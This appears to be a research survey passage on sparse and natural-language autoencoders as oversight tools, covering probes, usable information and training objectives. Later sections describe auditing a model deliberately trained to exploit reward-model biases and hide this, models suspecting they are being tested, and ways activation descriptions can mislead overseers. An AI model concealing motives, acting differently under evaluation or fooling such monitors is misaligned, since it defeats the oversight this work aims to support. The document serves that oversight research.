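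The DeepMind results started a debate about what few-feature probes can test. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that even an SAE that perfectly split activations into human concepts might not give better probes. In Marks's view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs in particular. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so if linear probes succeed at it and SAEs do not, that is still evidence against SAEs.

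Marks sees more promise in problems where no labelled data isolates the thing to be detected. For example, if every dishonest answer in the data is also an answer the user wanted to hear, no probe can learn from the labels which of the two to detect. A person who understands the features could remove the ones about pleasing the user. That is a fairer test of whether features are meaningful. The refitted probes test only whether the reconstruction keeps the fact, and Marks's objection does not apply to them because they use no individual features.

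Another participant in the discussion with Marks thought SAE probes start at a disadvantage because the code contains less information than the activation and is almost a linear function of it. An ideal reader could indeed do no better with the code than with the activation, but a linear probe in principle can, because the encoder's cut-off changes what it can compute. In the toy SAE described at the start, adding the "right" and "left" features gives the absolute value of an activation's first entry, which no linear probe on the activation can compute. In most of these experiments, though, linear probes on the code did not beat linear probes on the activation.

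### Choosing an action from a few on/off features

Unlike a probe, which predicts a label, a controller has to choose an action, and some mistakes are worse than others. Li and Shen measured this directly for their controllers, which ask for clarification, decline or assist. They used invented situations and three families of small models: Qwen2.5, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-4-mini.

For SmolLM2, two people independently rated one response for each action in each state, without seeing which action the policy called for. They scored five aspects of each response from 0 to 3, and a weighted average gave a loss between 0 and 1. They settled 100 of the 528 items together after disagreeing. The controller saw two on/off SAE features. The table gives the resulting information gaps for two SAEs trained from different random starts:

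| States | SAE | Gap with the features alone | Gap with the policy text as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 from policy areas not used to choose features | First | 0.1484 | 0.1166 |
| | Second | 0.1334 | 0.1082 |
| 80 that include areas used to choose features | First | 0.0776 | 0.0345 |
| | Second | 0.0990 | 0.0353 |

A gap of 0.1166 is about a third of a point on the raters' 0-to-3 scale, averaged over all requests. Supplying the policy narrows the gap but cannot close it, because the same policy requires different actions in different situations. In the original collection, each policy area has twelve states, four for each action.

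For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Li and Shen also separated missing information from limits on the rule and its training. They used an automatic judge and gave the controller only the features:

| Average loss | Layer 17, two features | Layer 19, sixteen features |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule with the full state | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Best rule of any kind on the features | 0.494 | 0.398 |
| Best rule in the permitted family | 0.530 | 0.444 |
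| Rule that training produced | 0.541 | 0.466 |

At layer 19, the excess loss consists of an information gap of 0.060, an accessibility gap of 0.047 and a fitting gap of 0.022. Better training alone could remove only the fitting gap, which is about a sixth of the total. Allowing rules that depend on pairs of features would reduce the accessibility gap to 0.007.

Li and Shen also report that at layer 19, the best rule that ignores the features has a loss 0.143 higher than the best rule that uses them, which puts the first rule's loss at about 0.541. Using the full state can therefore reduce a controller's loss by about 0.203, and an ideal rule on the sixteen features would achieve about 70% of that reduction. At layer 17, the trained rule's loss was also 0.541, so the controller did no better with its two features than by taking the same action every time.

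The audit tests only a few selected SAE features, each reduced to on or off, and the full SAE code might do much better. Li and Shen ranked features one at a time, so the top two on their list may not be the best pair. The mismatch they found between layers' reconstruction scores and their information gaps could therefore come from how they selected features or from the on/off cut-off, rather than from the reconstruction.

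Many of the gaps disappear when the controller receives more features, up to 64. That is encouraging, but with only 96 states, 64 on/off features may give nearly every state its own code. In that case, a gap of zero would not show how well the controller decides in new states.

The size of a gap also depends on how the responses are scored. Human and automatic losses had a rank correlation of only 0.379. On the 96 SmolLM2 states with the policy supplied, the automatic judge gave gaps of 0.0460 and 0.0430, less than half the human figures. This may be partly because the automatic scores average five responses per action, while the human ratings cover only one. The human ratings therefore contain more random error, which can increase a measured gap. Two automatic judges of Phi's responses agreed no better, with a correlation of 0.355. There is stronger evidence that the gaps exist than for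 how large they are, because they were positive under every scoring method for the main two-feature tests.

### Does a decision need the true features?

Many researchers hope that an SAE will find the features the model uses. This is hard to check on a real model because nobody knows the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activation vectors with 100 entries. Each vector was a sum of about 20 features drawn from a list of 3,200. They gave four SAE designs the right number of features and the right sparsity, and counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

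When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. One found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of features for every activation and recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the explained variance was about 71%. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common, so a rare hazard feature would probably have been missed.

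They then compared trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with partly random versions. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could turn by at most about 37 degrees during training. A third kept the encoder's directions random. For one SAE design, the trained SAE explained 85% of the variance, the version with limited turning 79%, the version with a random decoder 58%, and the version with a random encoder 60%.

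On probes that use a single feature, the differences were even smaller. At one sparsity level, a trained SAE and one with a fully random decoder both had an accuracy of 0.70, and one with a random encoder had 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With 73,728 features to choose from in Gemma-2-2B, some will match a concept by chance. An accurate probe on a few features is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. The version that could turn by 37 degrees is a weaker control than a fully random one, because this freedom raised the explained variance from roughly 58% to 79%.

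An overseer who uses the whole code may not need the true features. In the four-activation example, suppose an SAE's four features point along the diagonals instead of right, left, up and down. Each has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the nearest true feature, so none would count as recovered. But together they reconstruct every activation exactly, and a linear probe on all four can always tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe on any one of them gets at most 75% right, because the information about harm is spread across all four.

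Feature recovery therefore matters most when an overseer uses only a few features, as Li and Shen's controllers did. It also affects how well a small set of features can perform compared with a probe on the original activations. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which also uses artificial data with known features, the best SAE detected features with an F1 score of about 0.88. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. Linear probes trained on the original activations with correct labels scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so noisy labels cannot explain the shortfall.

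An SAE can even achieve lower reconstruction error by getting the features wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used artificial activations in which about 11 of 50 features were active at once, but allowed SAEs to use only 5. An SAE built from the true features had an average squared error of 4.88, while a trained SAE that mixed features together had an error of 2.73. In the toy model of Mencattini and colleagues, there was a similar incentive to merge concepts that often occur together. An SAE feature can also include negative components of features that seldom occur with it, so a feature for French poetry might partly depend on the absence of Harry Potter.

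Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that most SAEs in common use allow too few active features. On Gemma-2-2B, probes that use only a few features performed best at the number of active features their method recommends. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAEs with more active features gave better probes. A developer who compares SAEs by reconstruction error at a very low number of active features could therefore reject the SAE whose individual features would be most useful to an overseer.

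## What an overseer can use: sparse features and explanations in words

Probes and controllers learn from labelled cases how to read a surrogate. People mostly read surrogates in words, such as labels for the active features or a paragraph about the activation, and must work out for themselves what the words imply for a decision.

An ideal reader would often gain nothing from an explanation in words. Suppose an overseer has a prompt and the model's answer, and a program computes an explanation from the two. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that this explanation cannot raise an ideal reader's expected payoff, because it adds no information to what the overseer already has. Yet people ask for explanations and expect to make better decisions with them.

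The puzzle goes away if real readers fail to extract everything from the evidence they have, or if the explanation draws on a source they lack. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) works out when a language model's activations are such a source. An overseer who knows the model's weights could compute every activation from the prompt, so an ideal reader in that position would learn nothing new from the activations. An overseer who doesn't know the weights can learn something about them from the activations, such as a tendency the model acquired in fine-tuning.

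### What an explanation is worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three values using payoffs instead of losses, so higher is better. Let x be everything the overseer can see about a case, z the explanation, and a the decision the overseer makes without it. U(·) is the highest expected payoff any rule can achieve with a given signal, and U(∅) is the highest with only the base rate. B is the average payoff people actually achieve.

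| Value | Formula |
|---|---|
| Theoretical | U(x) − U(∅) |
| Human-complementary | U(x) − U(a) |
| Behavioural | B with the explanation − B without it |

The theoretical value is the most that anyone could gain by using the details of each case. It doesn't depend on the explanation, and if it is small, no explanation can help much on that problem. It is the sum of U(z) − U(∅), which a reader could gain from the explanation alone, and U(x) − U(z), which is available only from the other details.

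The human-complementary value of an explanation is U(a, z) − U(a), which leaves out information that people already use. U(a) is the payoff of an ideal reader who sees only the person's decisions, so it includes the value of what the person noticed even if they set their threshold badly.

In the earlier examples with the flag, 5% of requests are harmful and the losses are 10 and 1. If a perfect reading of the conversation would settle every case, it would reduce the risk from 0.5 to zero, so the theoretical value is 0.5. The flag alone reduces the risk to 0.195, so its value is 0.305.

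Suppose an overseer who reads the conversation without the flag blocks 60% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, for a risk of 0.248. The human-complementary value is therefore 0.248. If the overseer's mistakes are independent of the flag's among harmful requests and among harmless ones, the best rule is to block whenever either points to harm. This rule has a risk of 0.178, which is 0.070 lower than the overseer's risk without the flag. If the overseer instead blocked only when both pointed to harm, the risk would be 0.265. The flag's behavioural value would then be −0.017, because this overseer decides worse with the flag than without it.

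Guo, Ustun and Hullman also reanalysed two experiments with people. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that most influenced a classifier raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing two similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the three confidence intervals overlap, so the content of the explanations may account for little of the gain. In the other experiment, participants judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Most of those explanations added almost no information beyond what the participants' own decisions already contained, and a pilot without explanations could have revealed this in advance.

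### Information that a limited reader can use

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited skill. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this reader with one who must choose from a fixed set V of prediction rules. Every rule f turns a signal x into probabilities for the state s, and the set has to let the reader ignore the signal. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average logarithmic loss that any rule in the set achieves:

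H_V(s | x) = min over f in V of E[−log f(s | x)]

The usable information, or V-information, is the amount by which the signal reduces this loss:

I_V(x → s) = H_V(s | ∅) − H_V(s | x)

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, processing a signal can increase the usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the decrypted text for someone with unlimited computing power. An ordinary reader can use almost none of that information until a program decrypts the message.

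In the earlier example, where a request was harmful when exactly one of two features was on, the code contains one bit of information about harm. A reader who can only turn a weighted sum of the features into a probability can't use any of that information, because the best such rule always answers 50%. If a program computes whether exactly one feature is on and shows the reader the result instead, the same reader can use the whole bit. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality. As *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, the new feature only makes existing information easier to use.

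An explanation can help a limited reader in the same way, by reducing the reasoning they have to do. But Guo, Ustun and Hullman note that a reader who knows nothing about how explanations relate to the state can't benefit unless the explanation directly gives information about the state, for instance as a probability.

Reconstruction scores are also a kind of usable information. Suppose the reader has to predict the activation h instead of the state, and can only make Gaussian predictions with variance one half in every direction. The logarithmic loss of a guess ĥ is then ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a constant, so the usable information is the variance of the activations minus the smallest mean squared error the reader can achieve. Xu and colleagues prove that for linear regression this equals the fraction of variance explained (FVE) times the variance. FVE therefore measures how well one reader, the decoder,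 can use the code to predict the activation, but an overseer is a different reader who has to predict the state.

### An audit with one to five features

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied their framework to sparse autoencoders in an auditing experiment. They trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. For each test comment, they picked one of the two models at random and had it continue the text. The auditor had to say whether that model had been trained on toxic comments, and the payoff was accuracy.

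The auditor received the comment, the continuation, and descriptions of the one to five most important features from an SAE with 8,192 features. The language model Qwen3-14B wrote the descriptions from texts that strongly activated each feature, and it also served as the auditor.

An ideal reader gained more from the descriptions as their number rose to three, and nothing noticeable after that. With three features, the descriptions alone provided about 96% of the theoretical value. The simulated auditor gained much less:

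| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The fourth and fifth features added almost nothing for an ideal reader but doubled the auditor's gain. They may have repeated information in a form the auditor could use more easily. The auditor used only a small part of the information in the descriptions.

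The ideal reader has a large advantage in this comparison because it knows from labelled cases how often each group of descriptions occurs with each model. The simulated auditor had no examples or feedback. It had to judge whether the model was "toxic/harmful" without being told that there were only two models or that both were equally likely. A few labelled examples in the prompt might have closed much of the gap.

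The instructions also differed, since only the version with features told the auditor to act as a security analyst. The gain over no features could therefore come partly from the wording. This doesn't affect the rise from one feature to five, because all five versions used the same template.

A simulated reader costs little to run and can judge thousands of cases, so it is useful for finding explanations that deserve a test with people. If it does better with an explanation, at least one reader of ordinary text can use the information. A failure is weaker evidence, because another model, a better prompt or a trained person might succeed. The simulation also doesn't show how people would behave under time pressure, whether they would trust the descriptions too much, or what they would learn after a hundred cases. If the overseer will be a language model, the simulation is much closer to actual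 oversight, provided it uses the model and prompt the developer will deploy.

Small gains in accuracy can still matter in an audit because the state is the same in every case from one model, so an auditor can combine its judgments across cases. For example, if an auditor is right about 54% of comments from either model and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 comments is right 79% of the time. Errors that come from a shared misreading of the features would not average out like this.

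### Training a model to describe activations

An SAE produces numbers, and someone then has to label its features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses English text as the code, so it needs no separate vocabulary of features, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026.

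An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a prompt in which the activation replaces one token, and it generates a description. The reconstructor has only the model's layers up to the one that produced the activation, and it computes a vector from the description.

Copies of the model can't do these jobs without preparation, so the researchers begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a model might be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then repeats these steps:

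1. Run the original model on text and collect a batch of activations, scaled to length 1.
2. Have the verbaliser write descriptions of each activation.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into a vector, and measure its squared distance from the activation.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce that distance, as in ordinary regression.
5. Adjust the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, so that descriptions with smaller errors become more likely.

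The fifth step needs reinforcement learning because ordinary backpropagation doesn't work through the verbaliser's discrete choices of words. A KL divergence penalty also helps keep the verbaliser close to its earlier style.

The loop doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while FVE kept rising. With the warm start, they found little sign of a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly.

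### Reconstruction and usefulness during training

FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps and reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. Over the same period, the descriptions became more useful on five tests with known answers, such as whether they revealed a user's gender or occupation. Some gains were small. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

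Of the three models' NLAs, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five tests. The models differ in ability and the researchers trained each NLA for a different length of time, so this comparison doesn't prove that low FVE is harmless. But it does mean that a developer can't use FVE to choose between NLAs for different models.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed the training of NLAs for Qwen3-8B for longer and found that better reconstruction doesn't always come with more informative descriptions, even within one model. Every score improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem or to reveal when an author had written a passage. They suggest that the verbaliser may replace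 this information with details more useful to the reconstructor. The ability to name a secret word that a model was hiding kept improving for most of the training.

Bazzani and Mossing also found a clear case of processing that makes information usable. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer the age group of a blog's author, the period of a piece of prose, or the native language of an essay's writer. It was given either the text or descriptions of its own activations at several points in the text. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the questions, it was more accurate with the descriptions. Qwen had computed the activations from the text with the same weights, so they contain nothing it couldn't have computed from the text. However, the verbaliser that wrote the descriptions had also learned from summaries by a stronger Claude model, so some of its skill may have come from those summaries.

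The advantage depends on the reader. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better with the texts alone than Qwen did with the descriptions. An overseer who can read the conversation well may therefore gain little from a description of what a weaker model noticed in it.

### False claims

Descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were true more often than specific claims. For example, given a text on Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that does not appear in the text.

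The researchers then deleted claims from the descriptions one at a time and reconstructed the activation from what was left. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, which suggests that the reconstructor relies more on true claims. But deleting an on-topic false claim increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. The differences were noisy within single texts, so the reconstruction error is only a weak check on any one claim.

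False claims that help reconstruction are a problem for oversight. A description that names the wrong chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history, which is most of the information needed for reconstruction. Similarly, a description could correctly report that a user is asking about dangerous household mixtures but get the user's purpose wrong. If the actual and described purposes lead to similar activations, the mistake does little harm to reconstruction, even though the overseer's decision depends on the purpose.

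Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes and trusting a claim more when it recurs at several nearby tokens, since recurring claims were more often true. Bazzani and Mossing used another language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. This made the descriptions more accurate when done for a short final phase of training. When done throughout training, it reduced false claims mainly by making the verbaliser's descriptions vague.

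### Similar scores with different words

A reconstruction score doesn't measure whether words have their usual meanings, so no score, however high, can guarantee that a person will understand the descriptions correctly. To prove this, Denamganaï imagines rewriting every description with a fixed, reversible substitution. For example, suppose "harmful" and "harmless" are swapped throughout the verbaliser's descriptions, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. The reconstructor then receives the same text as before, so every reconstruction and the FVE are unchanged. But an overseer who takes the new descriptions at face value would get every statement that uses either word backwards.

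The proof doesn't show how often training produces misleading descriptions. Denamganaï cites an experiment that comes closer to answering this, in which Zhang and Turner trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. The warm start used ordinary summaries for one and summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements for the other. After the main training, the FVE was 0.70 for the ordinary NLA and 0.68 for the other, but a language model judged 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the other's.

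The main training did not push the two NLAs towards the same statements. It lowered the plausibility of the first NLA's claims from 21% to 7.6% and raised that of the second NLA's claims only from 0.08% to 0.7%. It did remove statements useless for reconstruction. In another run, Zhang and Turner ended every summary in the warm start with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, and the verbaliser soon stopped repeating it.

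One likely reason for the similar scores is that the reconstructor gets most of its information from the last paragraph of each description, which is about the final token. Even the deliberately false summaries usually quoted that token correctly. An NLA trained only on these last paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. So an overseer might read two paragraphs about a conversation's subject that contribute almost nothing to the score.

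These experiments used a small model and less training data than Anthropic's. The claims from the NLA for Opus 4.6 are far more plausible, and the text supports 64% of those about themes and 24% of those about details. But that NLA's FVE is 0.61, which is lower than the FVE of either of Zhang and Turner's NLAs.

### Telling true accounts from false ones

An overseer often has to decide between two accounts of the same conversation. Denamganaï tested whether an NLA's descriptions help with this. For each of about 95 real conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts, then changed one or two details in each to produce up to eight false versions. One false version changed a story about reality-shifting into one about time travel. Another language model then read the NLA's description of a single activation near the end of the conversation and picked the account that best fitted it.

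Some rivals look wrong even without evidence, so Denamganaï reran each test with the description of a different conversation as a baseline. The gain is how much of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score the right description closes. It was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The same reader gained 92% to 100% from the transcript.

The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation they came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen across several ways of reading them or the activation. We would expect this from the training objective, because accounts of different conversations correspond to quite different activations, while an account with one false detail may correspond to nearly the same activation as the true one.

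The test is hard for a single short description, which may not mention the detail that was changed. It also covers only facts that an overseer could check in the transcript. Descriptions would be more valuable if they revealed facts about the model that no transcript contains, so Denamganaï also tested whether they reveal if a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe on the activation could detect this, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers recovered little from them.

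Bazzani and Mossing got little improvement on a similar test from longer training or better NLAs. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done without a hint. Denamganaï's probe result is evidence against this, although it comes from other models and a different version of the test. If the probe is right, the activation contains the information, but it is lost when the activation is put into words.

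### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

The best evidence that descriptions can help an overseer comes from a complete audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. One of the biases was a preference for recipes that include chocolate.

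The auditor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the target and use different sets of tools. It succeeded if its report showed that the target knew these biases were a documented phenomenon. With an NLA, the auditor could succeed without access to the target's training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical successful audit, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

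An SAE trained on the same kind of general text did not reliably help. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA helped the auditor find this connection, though it did not significantly increase the number of biases the auditor discovered. The NLA gave no benefit when the auditor could search the early training data, because a search for "reward model" found the invented documents almost at once.

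Two details of the set-up favoured the NLA. Its verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained traces of the invented documents, and a description might draw on those weights as well as on the activation. This doesn't matter to an auditor who wants leads, but it weakens the claim that the text reflects what the activation contains. The researchers also found that an earlier grading rule undervalued reports based on evidence from inside the model, and changed it to give such evidence more credit.

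Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions of Opus 4.6 to look for another hidden state, the suspicion that it was being tested. No one can observe this suspicion directly, so they checked whether the descriptions changed as expected when they altered the situation. Descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often, or no more often, after the researchers made the prompts more realistic. In seven of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one description that mentioned testing, although the model never voiced the suspicion. These results support comparing evaluations with one another, but a rate of 20% does not mean the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time.

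These rates depend on which tokens are sampled, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation and takes too much compute to run on every token of a long conversation. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript. In a test of whether Opus would resort to blackmail, the NLA explanations of these tokens revealed the suspicion less often than the model openly stated it, probably because the statements took up only a small part of each response.

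Averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens reduces the computation needed to cover a long text, but Bazzani and Mossing found that it made secret words harder to recover, since these appeared mostly at one position. It made fabricated information easier to detect until the averaging window extended beyond the fabricated passage.

The choice of layer matters as well. In the audit of the misaligned model, the successful NLA was trained on a layer just before the middle. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so an auditor who had chosen that layer could easily have missed the motive behind the biases.

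## Training a surrogate to keep what a decision needs

Squared error penalizes errors of the same length equally in every direction, whether or not a decision depends on that direction. Researchers have tried three changes to SAE training: matching the model's outputs, protecting a family of readouts, and using text from the domain that matters. Each change penalizes some errors more and others less.

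In the earlier four-activation example, surrogates A and B have the same squared error, although only A loses the entry that marks harm. B is better for protecting readouts, but A is better for matching outputs if the model's later layers use only the first entry.

### Matching the model's outputs

An end-to-end SAE trains on the quantity that the patching test measures. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, kept the model's weights frozen and minimised:

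KL divergence between the original and new predictions + φ × total size of the code

Reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer doesn't appear in this objective. A second version adds the squared error in the activations of all later layers, to discourage reconstructions that produce the same answer by a different route. The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that add similar amounts of loss:

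| Training objective | Active features per token | Features in use | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Outputs | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Outputs and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active features, both end-to-end versions added less than 45% as much loss as the ordinary SAE. Training them took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

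The SAE trained on outputs alone was much worse than the ordinary SAE at reproducing the activations of later layers. Runs from different random starts also found quite different features, so many codes can apparently lead to the same predictions. Excluding the first token, the output-only SAE's reconstructions had on average only 31% of the length of the original activations, against 92% for the ordinary SAE. GPT-2 normalises activations before using them, so this shrinkage has little effect on later layers, but it can change the result of a fixed probe with a threshold. Including the later layers in the objective made the features stable across runs and brought the later activations about as close to the originals as the ordinary SAE did.

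Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a faster way to get a similar benefit. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, scaling it in each batch so that both terms counted equally. This reduced the added loss by 20% to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, the short fine-tuning matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active features, in about half the time, but did worse with 20. A very small adjustment to the SAE's weights produced more than half of the gain, so much of the added loss seems to come from a simple error.

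Fine-tuning on the KL term alone gave almost exactly the same loss but significantly worse squared error, so a developer has little reason to leave squared error out.

Lower added loss did not reliably make the features more useful. Karvonen ran the fine-tuned SAEs through SAEBench, which includes a test of whether editing features can change one attribute of a city, such as its location, without changing another, such as its language. SAEs with a sparsity penalty improved on this test but got worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. For SAEs that keep the k largest entries, the changes were smaller and mostly in the opposite direction. Fully end-to-end SAEs scored clearly lower on several of the tests, despite similar loss. Karvonen suggests that training on consecutive tokens instead of shuffled ones may partly explain this, and that the tests may give higher scores to tidy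 features than to the ones the model uses.

### Facts the model holds but does not use

Output matching can drop a fact even when the SAE has room for it. Suppose a feature has strength a, the code records it as z, and f measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its direction. For small errors in that direction alone, the objective is about:

½f(a − z)² + φz

The minimum is at z = a − φ/f, or at zero if a is below φ/f. With φ = 0.01, a feature with strength a = 1 and sensitivity f = 0.1 is kept at z = 0.9. A feature with strength 10 and sensitivity 0.0005 is set to zero, because φ/f is 20. Under squared error, the second feature would have been among the least likely to be removed.

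In the four-activation example, if later layers ignore the second entry, recording it raises the total size of the code from 7 to 8 without reducing the KL divergence. The best end-to-end SAE therefore leaves it out. This example corresponds to a model that recognises a harmful purpose and answers anyway. The SAE would also leave out a fact that the model acts on only in situations missing from the training text, such as after an unusual trigger. If later fine-tuning taught the model to act on the fact, an end-to-end SAE trained before then could miss the change.

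Braun and colleagues measured one such loss in an end-to-end SAE, which is trained on the model's outputs and later layers. Before layer 10 of GPT-2 small, activations at the first token have a very large component along one direction. The SAE reproduced this component almost perfectly at the first token (correlation 0.996) but poorly at other tokens (0.262). The model barely uses the component at those other tokens, since replacing it there with values from unrelated text changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01. An ordinary SAE preserved the component and had 593 features in the associated cluster, while the end-to-end SAE had 2. The researchers found no common meaning in those features, so dropping them may have been an improvement, but the end-to-end objective would also drop a fact about harm if the model barely used it.

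*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) separates the effect of the training objective from the effect of the information available. A model's last step is a linear map from activations to logits. If the map multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared logit error as an equal error in the second. Xiao and Wilson trained some sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on logits and others on the same information with this scaling removed. They compared the two kinds in 18 settings, covering three small language models, three sets of texts and two levels of sparsity. The logit-trained SAEs reconstructed the logits better in 17 settings and the unscaled representation worse in all 18. On SmolLM2-360M, the fraction of variance they explained was on average 0.027 higher for the logits and 0.057 lower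 for the unscaled representation.

Limited training may explain some of this trade-off. In a related test with only six possible outputs, longer training reduced the difference in logit reconstruction between the two kinds of SAE from 0.0198 to 0.0016.

Output matching is therefore a sensible choice when an overseer's loss depends only on the model's outputs on text like the training text, but not when the overseer wants to know what information the model has detected.

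### Protecting a family of readouts

Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAE penalises changes in what a refitted linear probe would predict. Let X be a matrix with one activation per row, for n tokens, and let y be a list of n target values, such as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty λ‖w‖². Its predictions for the n tokens are:

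K_X y, where K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

The matrix K_X, called the ridge prediction operator, doesn't depend on the target y, so the same matrix gives the ridge predictions for every target. The distortion of a target is the squared distance between the predictions from the original activations and those from the reconstructions, ‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖².

Deshpande's earlier example, where two reconstructions preserve different targets, has two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Setting λ = 0.5 gives nλ = 1. The first target is 1 for the first token and 0 for the second, and the second target is the reverse.

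| | Reconstruction 1 | Reconstruction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First token | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second token | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) |
| Total squared error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Active features per token | 1 | 1 |
| Distortion of the first target | 0.037 | 0 |
| Distortion of the second target | 0 | 0.037 |

Distortion here means any change in the prediction, even one that makes it more accurate. For the first token on the first target, the ridge readout predicts 0.5 from the original activations, because the penalty pulls predictions towards zero. It predicts 0.69 from reconstruction 1, which is closer to the true value of 1.

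The full training objective combines this distortion, estimated on a sample of targets, with squared error and a limit on active features. Squared error is still needed because refitted readouts perform the same when the activations are rotated.

### The cost of leaving out a direction

Let σ² be the sum of squared activations along one of the principal directions of X. Leaving that direction out costs σ² under squared error. If all targets have equal weight, the cost in readout distortion is:

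(σ² / (σ² + nλ))²

This cost never exceeds 1. Once a direction is strong enough for a ridge readout to use it easily, more variance adds almost nothing. In the earlier example with a topic coordinate of variance 99 and a hazard coordinate of variance 1, and with λ = 1, the costs are:

| Direction left out | Squared error per token | Readout distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 99 | 0.98 |
| Hazard | 1 | 0.25 |

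The topic direction counts 99 times as much as the hazard direction in squared error, but only about four times as much in distortion. Surrogates A and B in the four-activation example have equal squared errors, but with the same λ, A has a distortion of 0.25 and B has a distortion of 0.00005.

But the order of the two directions has not changed. Deshpande proves that when a reconstruction can keep only a fixed number of directions and all targets count equally, keeping the directions with the most variance is optimal under both objectives. The theorem does not cover sparse codes, which can use different directions for different tokens.

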